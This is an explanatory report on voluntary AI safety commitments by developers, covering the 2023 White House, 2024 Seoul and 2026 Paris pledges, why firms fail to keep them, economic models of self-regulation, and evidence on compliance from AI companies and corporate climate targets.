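# Voluntary safety commitments that developers may be unable to meet: incentives, penalties, compensation and disclosure

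## What a voluntary safety commitment is, and why a firm may fail to meet one

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required the firm to make. Chemical makers and other polluting industries published such promises long before AI companies did. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, and in some cases withhold them if nobody can make them safe. Companies often make these promises without being sure they can keep them, because the models and some of the safeguards do not exist yet.

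A legal obligation binds a firm whether or not it agreed, but a voluntary commitment can also have legal consequences. Seven AI companies gave the White House a set of safety promises in July 2023. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the announcement had no terms on enforcement. It also warns that a company that ignored its own published promise could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. The agency has previously found that breaking certain public promises can count as such a practice.

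Participation is deciding to make a commitment, and compliance is keeping it. Participation is easy to observe because anyone can count signatures. For example, Google and Meta signed the White House promises in 2023 and a further set in Seoul in 2024, but did not join the Paris Call of November 2026. Outsiders need far more information to judge whether a signatory has kept its promises, such as a promise to test its models in a certain way.

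Many voluntary commitments now appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish how they assess severe risks from their models and what safeguards they will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The shared elements include capability thresholds, security for the model, and limits on how the company deploys it. The frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments, under which stated safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Its original policy called for stricter protection against misuse and theft for such a model.

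People disagree about whether such a document commits anyone to anything. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's framework, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. A defender replied that a completely new kind of risk management was always likely to change dramatically. The critic is right that a revisable promise is weak, since readers cannot count on the company to leave it in place when keeping it becomes painful. It may still be a promise, though, because readers can rely on it until the company changes it.

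### From the White House to Paris

The White House promises of July 2023 had eight parts (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The companies agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

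Company frameworks appeared the same autumn. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also contains the strongest promise of the series, that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard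 can keep the risk below the threshold.

Lawmakers began to build on these documents in 2025. Anthropic says that SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act are starting to require developers to write and publish such frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, but that most risk management remained voluntary.

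The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Its developer signatories promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. All signatories also promised to work on a common framework for evaluating models and on sharing warnings of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the text sets no shared risk limits, that a French safety group thinks it lacks enforcement power, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The list of participants has also changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies and describes the list as open. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*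 (2026), published a day later, names nine states, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI missing.

### Four reasons for failure

A company may fail to keep promises like these because the standard is technically unachievable, because meeting it costs more than expected, because the wording is too vague for anyone to tell what would count as keeping them, or because the company chooses to break them.

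The clearest example of a standard out of reach is the highest level of security for model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts and defined five levels of security, each aimed at a more capable class of attacker. The highest, SL5, could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's best state hackers. Its measures include storing the weights on a completely isolated network, protecting them with eight independent layers of security, and using only hardware and software that the company makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. RAND concluded that achieving SL5 is "currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would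 probably require help from the national security community.

The word "currently" matters in that sentence because RAND left out measures that would need novel research, so it was describing something that engineers had yet to build. Some of its experts thought the measures for level three would hold against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best attackers. Two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard meant to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work, and up to $1 billion. They leave open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without the government, and whether anyone can reliably detect data that a sophisticated adversary has poisoned.

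Timing makes this worse for an if-then commitment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the project behind the draft, says that on the default path AI will likely be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The commitment's condition would then be met before the promised safeguards were ready. Anthropic had come close to this position. Its earlier framework described a future standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", according to a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure*. When Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026, it cited RAND's finding to illustrate how hard some safeguards are for one company to achieve alone. When a firm fails because it could not have reached the standard, the failure is inability in the strict sense.

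Any company can stop training a model, but stopping may put it at a disadvantage. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic reports that it introduced its third level of safeguards at "reasonable costs", and that it had always expected the later levels to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be coordinating by then, but they were not. This is the company's own account, and a firm that simply no longer wanted to keep its promise could give the same explanation.

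Vague wording causes a different problem, because nobody can establish whether the firm met its commitment. In 2023 the companies promised the White House a public report on every new "significant" release within scope, but nobody defined "significant". The scope covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with no measure of overall power. Under a literal reading, a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best one on the market and owe no report. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identifies a larger gap, which is that the companies promised red-teaming but did not specify how the results would affect the decision to release. A developer could find a serious flaw, release the model anyway and still have kept that promise. Under the Paris Call, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and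 proportionate to the risk", but the text does not settle who decides what is appropriate.

Tighter wording helps only if someone can make the measurements it requires. The Seoul signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, which had written thresholds into its policy before Seoul, found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway. A less cautious company could have concluded from the same evidence that the safeguards were not required, and no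 outsider could have shown that it had broken its commitment.

Finally, a firm may break a commitment deliberately. In 2018, after employees protested against the military contract Project Maven, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape (Wildeford, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*). Google could have kept the pledge, since declining a line of business requires no new technology. It withdrew openly, which is better than a concealed breach, but Wildeford objects that a company can withdraw a pledge at any time, for any reason, and may face no consequences.

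A more recent accusation against OpenAI is harder to classify. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a watchdog's charge that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI can easily publish a report, so if the charge is correct, the company could not convincingly say it was unable to keep the commitment. If the dispute is over which models or risks the commitment covered, the wording would be partly at fault.

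Outsiders can seldom tell why a firm has failed to meet a commitment. In July 2026 a third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), but a retreat looks much the same from outside whatever caused it. When Anthropic added a late exception for some insiders to its security standard, the critic AI Lab Watch presumed that the company could not meet the old version. That may be right, or meeting it may have slowed research more than Anthropic would accept. Public data would not have settled the question, because no company publicly states which of RAND's security levels it meets. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting model weights, could only estimate that most leading developers were between the second and third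 levels.

A firm that chose to break a commitment has good reason to claim that it was unable to meet it, and a firm that really was unable will struggle to prove it. Punishing a firm that had a choice may deter it from breaking another commitment. Punishing a firm that was unable to comply cannot produce a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, and it may lead firms to promise less. But without any punishment, the public has little reason beyond the firm's reputation to trust the commitment. The open question is how to design commitments that firms have reason to make and the public has reason to believe.

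## When it pays a firm to publish a promise it may not keep

A firm benefits from a safety promise as soon as it publishes it, but learns what the promise costs only later. Economists who study pollution were puzzled that companies made such promises. They expected firms to use the state to raise their rivals' costs, so a sudden enthusiasm for raising their own costs looked "strange, if not downright suspicious", as Lyon wrote in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. The usual explanation is that the firm gets something in return.

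### What the firm gets in return

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, sort the explanations for self-regulation into market motives and political ones. The market motives arise because some customers, employees and investors care about the environment and reward companies that protect it. The same reasoning applies to AI safety. A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the developer with a published safety framework, and so may a researcher with several job offers.

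The reward for joining can be small. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) examines why Johnson and Johnson joined several US government programmes on energy efficiency. The company got case studies of other firms' savings, free software, technical hotlines and a database for comparing electric motors. There was no serious threat of regulation behind these programmes. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency typically used voluntary schemes when it had no legal authority to impose requirements. Publicity was also a motive. After Congress made companies report their toxic emissions, Dow, DuPont and Monsanto had a public relations problem, began cutting emissions voluntarily, and asked the EPA for formal recognition.

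These promises were fairly cheap to keep, though, and Lyon and Maxwell think at least some firms could have met the programmes' goals at little or no cost. The programmes are therefore not good evidence that the benefits of good publicity would cover the cost of something like the highest level of security for model weights.

A published promise can also help staff argue for safety spending inside the firm. A head of security who wants money for a new system can point to the promise, and the finance department then has to explain why the company should risk breaking it. Executives who worry about what they or their successors will do under pressure may value this constraint more than the publicity.

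The firm may also hope to influence its rivals, since a safeguard is less of a handicap if competitors adopt it too. In 2023, OpenAI published its framework about three months after Anthropic did. Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI, but both companies had made promises to the White House that summer, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

The political motive is that a promise may make a strict law less likely. Economists have studied this motive most closely, and the report covers it separately below, after comparing any of these gains with an uncertain cost.

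### A small model of the decision

This illustrative model uses numbers chosen for convenience. Let R be everything the firm gains by publishing, in any unit, such as millions of dollars. Let C be the cost of compliance, which the firm learns only after publishing and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Let x be the expected penalty for a breach, which is the chance that someone detects and punishes it multiplied by the size of the penalty. For example, a 20% chance of a fine of 100 gives an x of 20.

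Once the firm knows C, it takes the cheaper option. It complies when C is at most x, which happens with probability x/100, and in those cases compliance costs x/2 on average. Otherwise it breaks the promise and bears x. The average cost of having promised is therefore

(x/100)(x/2) + (1 − x/100)x = x − x²/200.

The firm publishes if R is at least this much. Suppose that R is 30.

| Expected penalty x | Chance of compliance after publishing | Average cost of the promise | R minus that cost | What the firm does |
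|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 30 | Publishes |
| 20 | 20% | 18 | 12 | Publishes |
| 36.8 | 36.8% | 30 | 0 | Just publishes |
| 50 | 50% | 37.5 | −7.5 | Stays silent |
| 100 | 100% | 50 | −20 | Stays silent |

At an expected penalty of 20, the firm gains by publishing the promise even though it will break it four times out of five. The highest penalty at which it will still publish is about 36.8, so a voluntary promise from this firm can never be more than about 37% reliable. Raising the penalty to 50 to get compliance half the time would instead lead the firm to publish no promise, and there would be no compliance at all.

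If publishing is worth R to the firm and R is below 50, the highest penalty it would accept is 100 − √(10,000 − 200R). For example, if R is 40, the highest penalty is about 55. If R is 50 or more, the firm would accept any penalty, because keeping the promise every time would cost it only 50 on average.

A legal obligation removes the firm's choice to stay silent. Lawmakers can set x at 100 and get full compliance. The average cost is then 50, which is 20 more than this firm would have accepted voluntarily.

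The law is not necessarily better, because the model does not measure what compliance is worth to everyone else. If it is worth 60 and penalties only transfer money, full compliance under the law yields 60 − 50 = 10 on average. The voluntary promise at its highest workable penalty yields about 15, because the firm skips safeguards that would cost 80 or 90 to produce a benefit of 60. Lawmakers who knew the benefit could do better than either by setting x at 60, which yields 18. If compliance is worth 200, the full-compliance law yields 150 and the promise about 67. The law and the promise yield the same when compliance is worth about 68. The benefit of safeguards against catastrophe is presumably far above any cost in the model's range, which favours the law, but the benefit of a minor reporting duty may not be.

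The model makes several other simplifications. The firm has no rivals, so complying never puts it at a competitive disadvantage. It either complies fully or not at all, and it cannot soften the wording of its promise. The law works perfectly, which no real law does. The cost of complying never exceeds 100, although in reality some safeguards are unavailable at any price. Whether to excuse a firm that cannot obtain one is a separate problem. The model also treats R as a fixed sum that does not depend on whether anyone expects the firm to comply, an assumption that matters a great deal for honesty.

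### Promising in order to avoid a law

A firm that expects a strict law has more to gain from promising, because voluntary restraint may make such a law less likely. Adopting restraint for this reason is called pre-emption by self-regulation.

The simplest version, in Segerson and Miceli (1998), *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, has a regulator and a polluting firm. They first try to agree on how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail, the legislature may impose a requirement, with a probability that neither side can change. Suppose the requirement would cost the firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. A firm that cares only about expected cost will accept any agreement that costs it up to 40.

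*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a related working paper by Segerson and Miceli, showed that a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that both prefer to waiting to see whether a law passes. Both can gain partly because an agreement may be cheaper to comply with and to administer. The agreed cut in pollution is generally larger when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut can even reach the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018), a review of the later literature, noted that several scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation.

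When an industry has several firms, each would prefer that the others make the promise, because a milder law, or none at all, benefits every firm, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely, but it need not prevent one. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) considered an industry that must meet a collective target or face a tax on emissions, and found that a subgroup of firms still has reason to take part. If the Paris Call makes strict laws less likely, Google and Meta will benefit even though they did not sign it, but they may have stayed out for other reasons.

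These models take the threat of a law as given. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a draft of an article published in 2000, explains where the threat comes from. The players are the firms in an industry and the consumers who buy its product and suffer from its pollution. The firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this choice and decide whether to pay to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the government sets a mandatory cut that depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the firms produce and sell.

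Firms can exploit the fact that lobbying is expensive for consumers. As a simplified example, suppose lobbying would win consumers a law worth 50 to them but cost them 20. If firms offer voluntary cuts worth 30, consumers gain as much as they would from lobbying, so they won't lobby. The firms give up less than the law would have taken, and they save their own lobbying costs.

How much firms offer therefore depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If organising costs more than any law would be worth, consumers never enter politics and firms offer nothing. As the cost falls, firms have to offer more. If it falls far enough, offering enough to keep consumers out of politics may become so expensive that firms stop trying and fight the law instead. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that public funding for consumer groups could therefore leave both consumers and firms worse off, by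 making firms give up on voluntary measures. They also argued for letting an industry agree on its voluntary standards without breaking antitrust law, because firms that coordinate can pre-empt a law in more situations than firms that act separately.

They tested the central prediction on releases of seventeen toxic chemicals in the United States, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. States with more conservation group members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, after allowing for the possibility that pollution affects membership. This is decent evidence that public pressure matters, but weaker evidence for pre-emption, because those states also have more customers, employees and journalists who dislike pollution, and a firm might cut its emissions to please them.

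Maxwell and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions on how the two sides' lobbying interacts, consumers are no worse off when firms make voluntary cuts to dissuade them from lobbying for regulation. If consumers lobbied anyway, the voluntary cuts would make them fight less hard and firms fight harder, so the law would add less. But the total cut, voluntary and mandatory together, would still be larger than if firms had done nothing. Consumers who could have had that result and chose not to lobby must be at least as well off as if they had lobbied without any voluntary cuts. However, the comparison is with a political process that, in the model, already produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and self-regulation may end up even further from the ideal.

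The result also depends on Maxwell and colleagues' assumption that the voluntary cut is binding, as when a firm builds cleaner equipment into its factory or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. AI developers' promises do not meet this assumption. A safety framework that the company can rewrite next year gives the public much less reason to stay out of politics.

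AI companies' voluntary promises do not seem to have prevented legislation so far, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks by law. The promises may still have made these laws milder. They may just as easily have made the laws easier to write, by giving legislators a text to copy.

### When self-regulation makes the public worse off

Fleckinger and Glachant add one more step and reach a less reassuring result. Their model has a firm and a regulator who wants what is best for society. The firm first cuts some pollution on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate a voluntary agreement for a larger cut. If the talks fail, the regulator proposes a law, and the chance that it passes depends on how much effort the regulator puts into arguing for it.

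The firm's early action weakens the regulator's effort to pass a law, because there is less left for the law to achieve. Suppose the full requirement would cost the firm 100, and the regulator's effort gives it a 60% chance of passing. The firm then expects to lose 60 if the talks fail. Now suppose the firm first takes modest steps costing 10, and the regulator reduces its effort, so the chance falls to 40%. If the talks fail, the firm's expected cost is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46. This makes the firm a tougher negotiator, since it will now refuse any agreement that costs more than 46.

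Fleckinger and Glachant proved that whenever the firm chooses to self-regulate before talks with the regulator, society ends up worse off than if the firm had not. The firm does so only when the regulator has strong bargaining power, because it expects a good deal from a weak regulator anyway and has no reason to spend money first.

The conclusion reverses if the regulator cannot negotiate and can only propose a law. The firm then always self-regulates, and society gains because the firm has cut some pollution even if the law fails. In another variant, the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, and self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. Whether self-regulation benefits society therefore depends on what the regulator can do next, which outsiders may not know.

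Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks in 2023 and then signed promises with governments in Seoul in 2024, which is roughly the harmful order. But the Seoul text contains the strongest promise of the series, so if the earlier frameworks made governments ask for less, the effect is hard to find in the wording.

Regulators may also have their own aims. Hansen (1997) studied policy settings where those aims matter and concluded that voluntary agreements could raise compliance costs and reduce social welfare. An effective legislative veto makes such agreements less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

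### Signing with no intention of complying

All of this assumes that firms keep their agreements. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped that assumption because almost no real agreement of this kind is legally binding. His model has a polluter, a regulator who wants what is best for society, and a legislature that cares about both the public interest and campaign contributions. The regulator and the polluter agree on a target, and the polluter then decides whether to meet it. If it doesn't, the regulator can punish it only by asking the legislature for a law, which the polluter will lobby to weaken.

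That punishment arrives late, and firms care less about a cost next year than about the same cost today. Under Glachant's condition, a firm complies if meeting the target costs no more than the discounted cost of the law, including the cost of lobbying. Suppose the law and the lobbying would cost the firm 100, and the firm counts a cost in the next period at 80% of its value. It will keep an agreement that costs up to 80. It will break one that costs 90, but it will still sign it, because signing delays the law and reduces the present cost from 100 to 80.

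In this model the polluter will sign any agreement, because it will meet the target if doing so is cheap and will otherwise have delayed legislation. A signature therefore doesn't show whether the firm means to comply. The delay may be worth more in AI, where a company can release several generations of models while a legislature debates one bill.

The regulator knows this and has to choose between a modest target that the firm will probably meet and a law weakened by lobbying. When Glachant assumed that firms always keep their agreements, an agreement always did better than the law, because the firm would accept a stricter target to save the cost of lobbying. Without that assumption, an agreement does better only under some conditions. In the published version of the work, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), Glachant concluded that unenforceable agreements can improve on legislation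 when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. Effective lobbying makes the law a worse alternative to an agreement but also a weaker threat, so the firm will keep the agreement only if it gives enough weight to future costs.

In the small model, the threat of a law can raise both R and x. If promising makes a law less likely, the threat raises R and encourages firms to promise. If breaking the promise makes a law more likely, the threat also raises x and gives firms a reason to comply. A government that drops the threat as soon as companies have signed therefore loses most of the compliance.

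### When the promise is rational, and when it is honest

It is rational for a firm to publish a promise when the gain from publishing is at least the average cost of having made it, counting the cases in which the firm will prefer to break it. If the penalty for breaking the promise is small enough, this condition is very easy to meet.

To promise honestly, a firm must also intend to comply in the circumstances its readers would expect, and it must not let them believe its chances are much better than it thinks they are. It need not be certain of success, since people often make sincere promises about things that might go wrong. In the model, the firm with an x of 20 knows that it will comply only if the cost turns out to be below 20. If it publishes only the words "we will", it misleads people, even though it has not yet decided to break the promise.

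Penalties can deter some firms that already know they will break their promises. Suppose a firm knows that complying will cost 90, and its gain from publishing, R, is 30. At a penalty of 20, it publishes anyway, breaks the promise and keeps a profit of 10. At any penalty above 30, it stays silent because it would certainly pay more than it gained. If the firm does not yet know its cost, it will publish at penalties up to 36.8. When the penalty is between 30 and 36.8, the public can therefore infer from a published promise that the firm sees at least some chance of complying. This range is narrow, and no regulator could measure R well enough to aim for it. The range widens as R grows, and runs from 40 to about 55 when R is 40.

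Readers' beliefs matter even more. Suppose readers know the odds that the firm will keep its promise and value the promise accordingly. A promise certain to be kept would be worth 80 to the firm. At a penalty of 20, the firm has a 20% chance of keeping the promise, which is then worth 16 but costs 18, so the firm no longer publishes it. At a penalty of 50, the chance rises to 50%, and the firm publishes because the promise is worth 40 and costs 37.5. A stiffer penalty can therefore make publishing worthwhile when readers are informed, whereas with a fixed R it could only discourage the firm from publishing. This gives a company that wants to be believed a reason to ask for a penalty.

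If a promise certain to be kept were worth only 30 to the firm, publishing one it might break would be unprofitable at any penalty once readers knew the odds of its being kept. The firm could gain from publishing only while readers overestimated those odds.

Readers often do lack the information. *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2012) models a firm facing a quality standard that the government cannot enforce. If nobody can observe the product's quality, the firm always chooses low quality, whatever the standard. Lawsuits can change that when penalties are large, the firm cares about future business, and bad products are likely to cause disasters. So can activists, if they gain enough from exposing the firm to justify the effort. Volden and Wiseman think self-regulation worked fairly well for internet privacy, and cite the tens of millions of Americans who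 were comfortable shopping online. That shows customers trusted the companies, but customers can trust a company that is not keeping its promises.

A practical test of a promise's honesty is whether the firm would still want to publish it if readers knew everything the firm knew about its chances of keeping it. A developer can pass this test by saying which safeguards it already has, which it expects to build, and which nobody yet knows how to build. Whether Anthropic's original promise was honest depends a good deal on how clearly the company told people in 2023 that it might never reach the later levels of safeguards on its own.

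## How well commitments are kept when nothing is owed for breaking them

In the small model above, a firm that faces no penalty publishes its promise and never keeps it. Real companies keep some of their promises, partly because doing so can cost them nothing. A firm may have already planned the safeguard, or may save money by adopting it.

For the same reason, a kept promise may have achieved nothing. If a developer promises to test its models but would have tested them anyway, the promise hasn't made anyone safer. It therefore matters both whether firms kept their promises and whether promising changed what they did. Researchers have barely begun to study whether AI companies keep their promises. Economists have studied both questions in the chemical industry for decades, with much better data.

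### What AI companies can show for their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. It covers the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their text. For the commitment to protect model weights, for example, the three indicators are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

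The researchers gave a company a point for an indicator if they found that the company's own public documents showed it had done what the indicator describes. They excluded leaks, press reports and anything published after 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%). Scores also varied widely between commitments.

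| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording was so vague that the researchers set a low bar |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with the government |
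| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The two figures for model weights differ because Palantir scores zero in the paper's text but full marks in its detailed results. Securing weights is the lowest-scoring commitment with either figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of its three indicators.

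Companies that disclose little about their security may have reasons other than neglect. Describing their defences could help attackers, and some signatories largely don't develop models, so the promise made little sense for them. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each indicator, so others could probably disclose more without helping attackers. That seems right, but it doesn't show that security is poor, since companies that disclose nothing may still protect their systems well.

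The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. The first group had slightly more time to publish documents, but both had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely to exist because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this explanation. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and averaged 74%. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37%, below the later group's average. This is only one company, but its score suggests that being a large developer matters more than having signed early.

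These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so they can understate or overstate actual compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score zero on them. A company could also earn points with documents that no outsider had checked. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

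OpenAI got full marks on the three red-teaming indicators, but these don't cover how long the tests took or whether anyone acted on the results. A year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

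The study also has no comparison group, since all sixteen companies had signed. It therefore can't show whether the promise changed any company's behaviour.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores, published in December 2025, ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Anthropic did much better in the White House study because that study measured only whether it could document what it had promised, and the promises were modest.

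A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion would score 54%. Most companies could therefore promise much more without going beyond what a competitor has already promised. This doesn't prove that they could keep these promises, since the competitor may not be able to either.

SaferAI's scores depend on the standard it uses, which comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is also on the scoring team. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. Their evidence on whether companies keep their commitments is indirect. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. When a company keeps no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has made a sensible update or backed away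 from a commitment.

### What happened to climate targets for 2020

Corporate climate targets are easier to check because they usually come with a number and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting greenhouse gases ended in 2020. The firms had reported these targets to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it buys.

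By their own account, 633 firms (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due, without ever reporting that they had met them. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared".

Some of these firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. In 2020, the airline's financial statements no longer mentioned its target for that year, but it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045. A new target may be a real improvement, but it also delays by several years the date when the firm can be held to account.

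Most of the disappeared targets were probably failures. Where one of these targets was an absolute cut in emissions, the researchers could work out the result from the firm's published figures, and 63% of these firms would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 200 more firms missed their targets, and the true failure rate was about 28%, not 8.5%. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

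These outcomes drew little attention. The researchers found news coverage of only three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and of none of the disappearances. Twelve firms issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had succeeded. The researchers could find sustainability reports for 78 of the firms that failed, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure in their reports.

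Jiang and colleagues then compared firms that missed their targets with firms that met them, before and after the results. They found no significant difference in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment. But firms' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced their targets. In terms of the small model, R was positive and x was close to zero.

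Firms may have been penalised for admitting that they missed a target. Articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx put the missed target in the headline. Between the day before the article and ten days after it, the two firms' shares fell about 6% and 4% further than expected, though other news could have contributed. Both firms also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. All three firms that got press coverage had admitted the failure in their own reports, so a firm that wanted to avoid attention had good reason to stop mentioning its target.

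In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of firms' targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere, so legal pressure to disclose did not obviously help. The researchers suggest that firms under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it. Alternatively, firms in other countries may be reporting successes that would not hold up if checked.

The firms reported their own results, and the sample leaves out firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. Firms with 2020 targets also had higher market values and better environmental records than other firms reporting to CDP, so a typical firm might have done worse. Even so, 61% is far above the zero that the small model predicts when there is no penalty. The average target was a cut of about 24% over several years, which many firms may have achieved through ordinary energy savings. In that case, the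 target made little difference.

### Whether the promise made the difference

Selection can bias a comparison between firms that made a commitment and firms that did not, because firms choose whether to join, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Suppose one group of firms was going to cut pollution by 30% anyway and another by 10%, and only the first group joins a voluntary programme. Firms in the programme would cut pollution by 20 percentage points more than the others, even though the programme had no effect.

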